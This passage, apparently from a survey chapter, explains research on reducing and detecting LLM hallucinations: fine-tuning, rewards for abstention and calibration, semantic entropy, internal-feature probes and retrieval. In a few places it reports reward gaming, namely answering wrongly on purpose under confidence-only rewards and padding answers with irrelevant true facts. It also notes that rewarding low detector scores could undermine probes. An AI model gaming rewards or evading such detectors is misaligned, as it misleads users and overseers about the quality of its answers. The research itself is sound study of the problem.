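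Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to give answers that its knowledge does not support. But the new facts may also have interfered with the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Either effect would lower accuracy. The experiment also covered only one model and short answers.

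When the model didn't know half the answers in the fine-tuning set, replacing those answers with "I don't know" prevented the loss of accuracy from longer training. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

### The default answer

A model that cannot work out the answer to a training question can still learn what kind of answer such questions usually receive. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model later defaults to that kind of answer on unfamiliar questions.

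Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the correct answers to questions unfamiliar to the model were always B or C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. As new questions became less familiar, the model's guesses shifted towards an even split between B and C. When the correct answers were spread evenly in both groups, the guesses approached an even split among all four letters.

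When Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, it abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. Examples of abstention therefore have to match what the particular model doesn't know. A dataset made for one model may teach another to guess, or to decline questions that it could answer.

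### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually grades answers as right or wrong, so if every training problem has a solution, "I don't know" never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models this way and then gave them unsolvable problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unsolvable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, even though the prompt told it to say when it didn't know.

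In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers and gives the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues deleted the detail that the list starts at 1, so the problem had many possible answers. A model trained in the standard way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

In one experiment, researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, where only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B then declined to answer 81% of unsolvable word problems and 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 1% in both cases. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 90% to 88% on an easy test and from 55% to 47% on a competition test.

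The factual result is less impressive than it looks because the only factual questions in the evaluation were unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. Training may also have sometimes rewarded the model for giving up on a solvable problem, because another model, o3-mini, wrote the unsolvable versions used in training, and about 13% were faulty in a manual check.

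### Calibration before and after post-training

Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model's probabilities less informative. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it chooses between them in those proportions, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always gives the more likely answer, it is right 60% of the time and earns more reward. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 100%, so the probability no longer reflects the 40% chance that the answer is wrong.

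OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains a well-known example of post-training making a model less calibrated. Two plots group the model's answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark by the probability it gave them, and show how many in each group were right. For the base model, probability and accuracy almost match. For the post-trained model, the most confident answers are right less often than their probabilities suggest. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

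The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also learned from preferences between pairs of answers. The study attributes the difference to the training objectives, because predicting example text rewards accurate probabilities and the preference objective does not.

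But post-training does not always damage calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes were better calibrated than their base versions. Developers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards. The method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% by comparing it with a small pretrained model, without needing the correct answers. This correction does not change the answers themselves.

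### Rewards for accurate long text

Developers can instead make factual accuracy the goal of training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this for biographies and medical answers without human labels. They had a Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored each by its factual precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. For every pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the higher score as preferred.

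They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text $y_w$ more probable relative to the rejected text $y_l$. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this training, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes from the copy. Compared with Llama 2's chat version, the trained 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower error rate in biographies and a 40% lower one in medical answers.

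Precision alone is a risky goal, because a model can raise it by writing less. When Tian and colleagues ranked pairs of responses using Wikipedia, their model gave more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. Ranking the pairs by the model's own confidence nearly improved both measures, but not quite.

Kang and colleagues used a reward that counts claims. A biography or plot summary earned 2 points for each correct claim and lost 3 for each incorrect one. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being right, including it earns on average

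$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3,$$

and leaving it out earns 0. Including the claim pays only if $p$ is above 60%. A claim with an even chance of being right loses half a point on average, while one with an 80% chance gains a full point. The threshold does not depend on how many other claims the text contains, so a model cannot raise its reward by dropping claims that it is fairly sure of. However, a text full of claims that are each 70% likely to be right also earns a good reward, so this penalty is far too small to produce error-free biographies.

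Checking every training output with FActScore would have been too slow, so Kang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the points. This reward model's scores for unfamiliar claims are also guesses. If it is trained on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contain many correct claims that are unfamiliar to it, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The researchers therefore trained another reward model on text from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Unfamiliar claims in that text were mostly wrong, so this version gave them low scores.

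| Training | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's text | 64% | 80% |

The more accurate texts were also vaguer. For the film *The Whales of August*, the model fine-tuned on examples named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that the story is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. On average, it still made at least as many correct claims as the fine-tuned model, so most of the detail it left out was false.

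### Precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* applied reinforcement learning directly to long answers, with a version of VeriScore fast enough to check each one in under five seconds. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is meant to keep answers relevant. It is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

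The extra 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is correct, scores 1/2, while an answer with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 18/21, or about 0.86. Adding a claim raises this term on average only if the claim's chance of being right is above $F/(T+1)$. A claim added to the 20-claim answer must therefore be more than 86% likely to be right, and this threshold rises as the answer becomes more accurate. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and natural logarithms, the reward for detail lowers the threshold to about 77%.

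The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of terms. The results are averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
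| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers, because the model learned to add true general statements that did not address the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A relevance term in the reward largely stopped this, and the researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. It still made about 11 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22.

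Training on preference pairs had the same weakness. It raised precision to 67.8%, almost as high as the main model's, but the resulting model's win rate was only 37.8%. The researchers had used only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 10%, to stop the model from learning to write less.

All these figures come from automatic checkers, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive. The final evaluation used different models from those that gave the rewards, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned to satisfy one checker. But both checkers follow the VeriScore method, so they could share any weakness in it.

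*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist prepared before training with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The penalty discourages padding, though it could also discourage useful detail. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets users choose the balance between accuracy and detail by requesting a level of accuracy in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of 500 people or other subjects, each paired with a target level of accuracy. A cautious user could ask for fewer, safer claims, while someone looking for leads to check could ask for more.

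### Rewarding "I don't know"

For short questions, a reward can distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL* (a different team from those behind LongFact and SimpleQA), use

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{for an abstention} \\ -1 & \text{for a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

The training method samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. If two of ten responses are right, six are wrong and two abstain, the average reward is $(2-6)/10 = -0.4$. Right answers and abstentions both score above this average, so both become more probable. If abstentions also earned −1, the average would be −0.6, and training would discourage abstaining as much as answering wrongly.

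Wei and colleagues compared several ways to train Llama 3.1 8B. These are averages over four tests on which the model had to answer from memory:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
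| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model gave the most correct answers when trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but it stopped abstaining. With the three-way reward, it gave nearly as many correct answers as before training and well under half as many wrong ones. Fine-tuning it to say "I don't know" led to about as many abstentions as the three-way reward but far fewer correct answers, so the fine-tuned model was worse at choosing when to abstain.

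That fine-tuned model also declined tasks that the original model could do. On grade-school mathematics, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, whereas the original model solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

A reward for abstaining can also be set too high. If abstaining earns $a$ points, answering pays only when $2p - 1 > a$, so the required chance of being right is $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values on questions that came with retrieved documents:

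| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. About 63% of the lost answers were therefore correct. This fits the theory, because the change should affect questions that the model has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. A medical service might accept this loss, but it may not suit a general assistant, because more correct answers are withheld than false ones.

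The three-way reward judges only the final answer, so a model can still earn full marks after false reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factual score of the reasoning steps to the reward for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is one of the $N$ steps. This gives the model some credit for accurate steps even when the final answer is wrong.

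### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A wrong answer earns −1 if the model states full confidence ($q = 1$) and 0 if it states zero confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Stating the true probability $p$ that an answer is right earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

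The choice of penalty affects whether a model can get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer. Some earlier methods rewarded only accurate confidence, which a model can achieve by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero. A logarithmic penalty can still favor wrong answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$, which is worse than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem.

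They trained the model on questions that came with paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the necessary information, and then tested it on six other datasets as well:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
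| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on the original task. On other tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning increased it. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. The experiments also used a single answer per question. In a biography, the model would need to state a separate confidence for each claim, and readers might ignore dozens of percentages.

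### Use in released models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and developers publish few details about how they train their largest models to be factual. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took findings like theirs into account for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it had trained the models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge, but it did not publish the rewards it used.

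On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini abstained much more often than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers. Training that penalizes wrong answers could explain this difference, but so could fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples, which had a similar effect on PaLM 2-S.

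## Detecting fabrications from the model's own uncertainty

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still look for signs that a statement is a guess. One kind of detector asks the model the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree. Another uses the numbers the model computes while it writes. Neither needs a reference source, but both miss errors that produce no disagreement between answers and no detectable sign in those numbers.

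### Comparing repeated answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so even a reader who doesn't know the right one can tell that at least two are wrong. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) built a detector on this idea. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then used random sampling to generate 20 more versions of each. Another model checked each sentence of the original passage against all 20 versions, and the sentence's score was the share that did not support it.

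Human readers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 original sentences. Averaged over each passage, the detector's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Four extra versions worked almost as well as 20. However, the method can mistake omission for disagreement, because a version that leaves out a true fact also fails to support it.

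### Semantic entropy

Comparing the exact wording of answers also exaggerates disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with random sampling at a temperature of 1.
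2. Another language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. A program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c).$$

The standard version calculates $P(c)$ from the token probabilities of the answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. It works about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

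Suppose a model answers ten times where a chemist was born, and says Leeds five times, York three times and Hull twice. The simpler version gives

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers name Leeds, the entropy is 0, and if all ten name different towns, it is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy without grouping, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and asking the model whether its answer was true all scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

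Grouping can also go wrong. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The year alone does not imply the full date, so the method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues test a generated biography by splitting it into claims. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, and the original model gives three new short answers to each. They compute the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim for each question, then average it over the six questions. Regenerating a whole sentence wouldn't work as a test, because the new sentence may describe the person's job instead of their family.

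For example, a model might claim that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. If the new answers about the father's occupation were "minister", "teacher" and "engineer", the four answers, including the original, would form groups of two, one and one. Their entropy would be 1.04, out of a maximum of 1.39.

The researchers tried this on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Semantic entropy detected the 45 false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a text with 50 claims needs 900 new answers, besides the work of writing the questions and grouping the answers.

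### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model has learned from the web that Einstein failed mathematics, all ten samples may repeat it, and the semantic entropy is then 0. Agreement therefore doesn't reveal copied errors of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues say so themselves and aim only at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random draw. (The word is a trap for readers of this literature, because Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects, whether or not the wrong answer changes.)

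Some fabrications are as stable across repeated samples as correct answers, including many of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues collected. Sampling may also reveal less after reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, because the model then tends to repeat one answer.

More recently, *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) collected 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten base models and also found that correct answers were closer to one another in meaning than false ones. Labels for only 30 to 50 answers were enough to classify the rest with an F1 score above 90%. But the study kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where every sampled answer is wrong.

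A model's internal activity may help reveal some errors that persist under every rewording. Kim and colleagues compared detectors based on uncertainty and found that those that read internal activity were the best at catching such errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as the sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a large set. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models to look for features that track whether the model recognises a name.

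They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

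To find out whether these features affect the answers, the researchers switched them on by adding the feature's pattern $d$ to the model's numbers $x$ at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Switching on the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Switching on the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case the model invented an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" pattern from the model's weights reduced refusals sharply.

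These interventions were strong, adding patterns about twice the size of the existing activity, and they had weaker effects in larger models. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by making later parts of the model attend less to the name when they retrieve facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training may therefore teach a model to decline by using a recognition signal it already learned in pretraining.

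*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. If they suppress it for a name the model has learned few facts about, the model may fabricate an answer.

A model can recognise a name and still not know the answer. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that tracks uncertainty about the answer. Its activity just before an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to mentions of missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

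### Probes for long text

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. For token $i$, with internal activity $h_i$ in a late layer, the simplest version computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b),$$

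where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may lie in just one. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the "02" may be wrong.

To get training labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support. They also trained a stronger version that adds a few adjustable weights to the language model itself. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

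| Method | AUROC, long answers | Fabrications caught with 10% false alarms | AUROC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with added weights | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Unlike the simple probe, the added weights can change the model's text. In a smaller model, a penalty for such changes kept the text almost the same, and the AUROC was still 0.89. Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

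The labels contain errors. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% of the mistakes but also marked 16% of the unchanged names as false. The probes are also designed to detect invented names, but many errors link real names incorrectly, such as attributing *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman. The labels sometimes cover a whole phrase, which may help a probe catch some of these errors.

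### Missed errors and false alarms

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging. Suppose a text contains 50 names and dates, of which five are fabricated. The stronger probe in the table would flag, on average, 3.6 of the fabrications and 4.5 of the 45 correct items, so more than half the flags would be wrong. If only one item in 100 were fabricated, about 93% of the flags would be wrong. A higher threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fabrications.

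Obeso and colleagues tested this trade-off on SimpleQA by stopping the model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a set threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got under 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider that impractical for real products.

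### New subjects and new models

A probe may learn patterns specific to the subject of its training questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that read selected neurons in five models across six subjects, and the classifiers' scores fell almost to chance on subjects they were not trained on. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found a similar drop when they trained an established probe on general questions and tested it on biomedical ones.

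To reduce the drop, Yao and colleagues remove the part of the answer's activity $h_A$ that points in the same direction as the question's activity $h_Q$:

$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q$$

The removed part varies most from subject to subject, so a probe that reads only $v$ transfers better. By contrast, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that even an unmodified probe transferred well from trivia to biomedical questions in Gemma 3 4B. The AUROC scores are:

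| Detector | Trained on the tested subject | Trained on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Yao and colleagues, established probe | 0.76–0.83 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Yao and colleagues, modified probe | 0.75–0.80 | 0.72–0.78 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The last three rows all use questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, so the subject alone does not explain the disagreement. The studies used different models and probes. A developer should therefore test a probe on the subjects its users will ask about.

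Studies of transfer between models also seem to disagree because they use two different procedures. *CHORD* (2026) applied detectors trained on one model's internal activity directly to another's. Across three models of about 8 billion parameters, the detectors did little better than chance. Obeso and colleagues instead kept each probe on the model it was trained on and had that model read text written by other models. AUROC was then typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise found that a probe can evaluate answers from another family of models, and that the reading model's size mattered more than whether it had written the answer.

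Even when a separate model reads the text, a detector's performance depends on the type of text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested such detectors on a new dataset, where they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. A probe could also become less reliable if developers further train the model it reads, especially if they reward low detector scores.

The choice of method often depends on compute and access to the model. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, while Yao and colleagues' probes add less than 2%. When trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, their best version matched or beat a ten-sample method on all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Customers of a closed model usually cannot see its internal activity, but they can sample repeated answers or have an open model with a probe read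 the text.

### What to do with a flagged claim

Deleting a flagged claim works best for details that the text doesn't need, such as the exact day in a short biography. But at the error rates in the 50-name example, deleting every flagged name would remove more correct names than fabricated ones.

Hedging a claim keeps the information, but the wording must reflect the real reason for doubt. "Reportedly born in 1962" implies that somebody reported the year, when the model may have made it up. "The birth year is uncertain and needs checking" is more honest.

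When a source exists, looking a claim up is usually better than relying on the model's uncertainty, but flags can reduce the number of claims to check. In the same example, a writer would check about eight names instead of 50, but would miss one or two of the five fabrications. If missing even one would do serious harm, every claim needs checking, because a claim with a low uncertainty score can still be false.

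When a model's repeated answers disagree because the question is ambiguous, asking the user for clarification helps. For example, if the answers describe two people with the same name, a chatbot can ask which one the user means before it writes the biography.

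## Writing from retrieved sources

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt before or while the model writes. This makes open-ended generation more like summarising, because the model has a text to follow. The accuracy of the output depends on whether the search finds the right page, whether that page is true, and whether the model writes what the page supports.

### From a question to a cited answer

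Suppose a user asks for a paragraph about the film *The Best of Me*. A system with retrieval typically works like this:

1. The model turns the request into a search query, such as "The Best of Me film novel author".
2. A search program compares the query with an index of documents and returns the best matches.
3. Software cuts those documents into passages and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt.
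4. The model writes the paragraph from the longer prompt.
5. The model adds a reference to each statement that it took from a passage.

A retrieved passage that names Nicholas Sparks makes "Sparks" a much more probable next token than "Forman", but the model can still depart from the passage. The model usually generates the references too, so they can be wrong in the same ways as any other claim it makes.

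Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage $z$ into a list of numbers $d(z)$, and another turned the user's question $x$ into a list $q(x)$. A passage got more weight the better the two lists matched:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)\cdot q(x)\big)$$

In one version of the system, a text $y$ then got the weighted average of the probabilities that the generator gave it with each of the best passages:

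$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

If an answer is 90% likely given a passage with a weight of 0.7 and 20% likely given a passage with a weight of 0.3, its overall probability is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$.

Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index updates the answers without retraining. They asked the system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the holders correctly when using Wikipedia from the matching year, and 12% or fewer when using Wikipedia from the other year.

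In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called WebGPT, to search the live web. It sent queries to Bing, opened links, scrolled, and saved quotations, which it used to write an answer with references. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task. Current assistants work similarly but search more often and read more pages.

### Checking a draft

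Retrieval can also come after writing. RARR, a method that Luyu Gao and colleagues published in 2022, takes a finished draft and has a model write questions about everything the draft states. For the sentence "*The Best of Me* is a 2014 film of a novel by Gayle Forman", one question would be who wrote the novel. The system searches the web, and a model checks whether the passage it finds agrees with the draft. If the passage lists Nicholas Sparks as the novelist, the system replaces Forman's name and leaves the rest alone. RARR rejects edits that change too much of the text, because a model asked to correct one detail may rewrite others.

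Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar procedure, but the model answers the checking questions from its own memory. This can work because models often answer a direct question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. When a 65-billion-parameter Llama model listed people or things that fitted a description, only about 17% of its entries were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The model has to answer these questions without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes.

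On biographies, the best version of Chain-of-Verification raised factual precision from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that unsupported claims fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported claims fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The method can't supply a fact the model never learned, so an obscure birth date still needs a source.

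The more accurate a draft is, the more important it is that the checker leaves true claims unchanged. Suppose a text has 50 claims and one is false. A checker that corrects 80% of false claims but wrongly changes 1% of true ones removes 0.8 errors on average and adds 0.49, so the new errors cancel more than half of the benefit.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

A chatbot's search can miss the right page even when the page is easy to find. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight chatbots with search by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Google returned the original article among its first three results for every excerpt, but the chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Errors that confuse two people with the same name are harder to count, because each statement may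 have a real source about the wrong person.

Sometimes the search finds a relevant page that lacks the needed detail. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a September 2026 test of this situation. The company, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, gave 16 models web pages with one detail missing and a misleading substitute nearby, such as the name of a fact-checker on an article with no named author. The models filled in the missing detail 70.7% of the time. When instructed to return an empty value for anything not on the page and not to guess, they did so 20.2% of the time. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol invented the detail in 6 of 36 cases, down from 30, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1, down from 14. Firecrawl, a paid service for extracting data from web pages, invented it in 24 of 36 cases even with the instruction. The company ran each system only once and built the pages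 to mislead, so ordinary pages should cause fewer inventions. Still, the instruction is easy to add, and every model did better with it.

The retrieved page may itself be false, as with the invented eye disease. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent news that they had previously refused, but sometimes led them to use unreliable sites.

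A model that can answer a question correctly without sources may still repeat a false answer from a retrieved page. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou put altered facts into passages and found that six models replaced a correct answer with the passage's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered fact was implausible.

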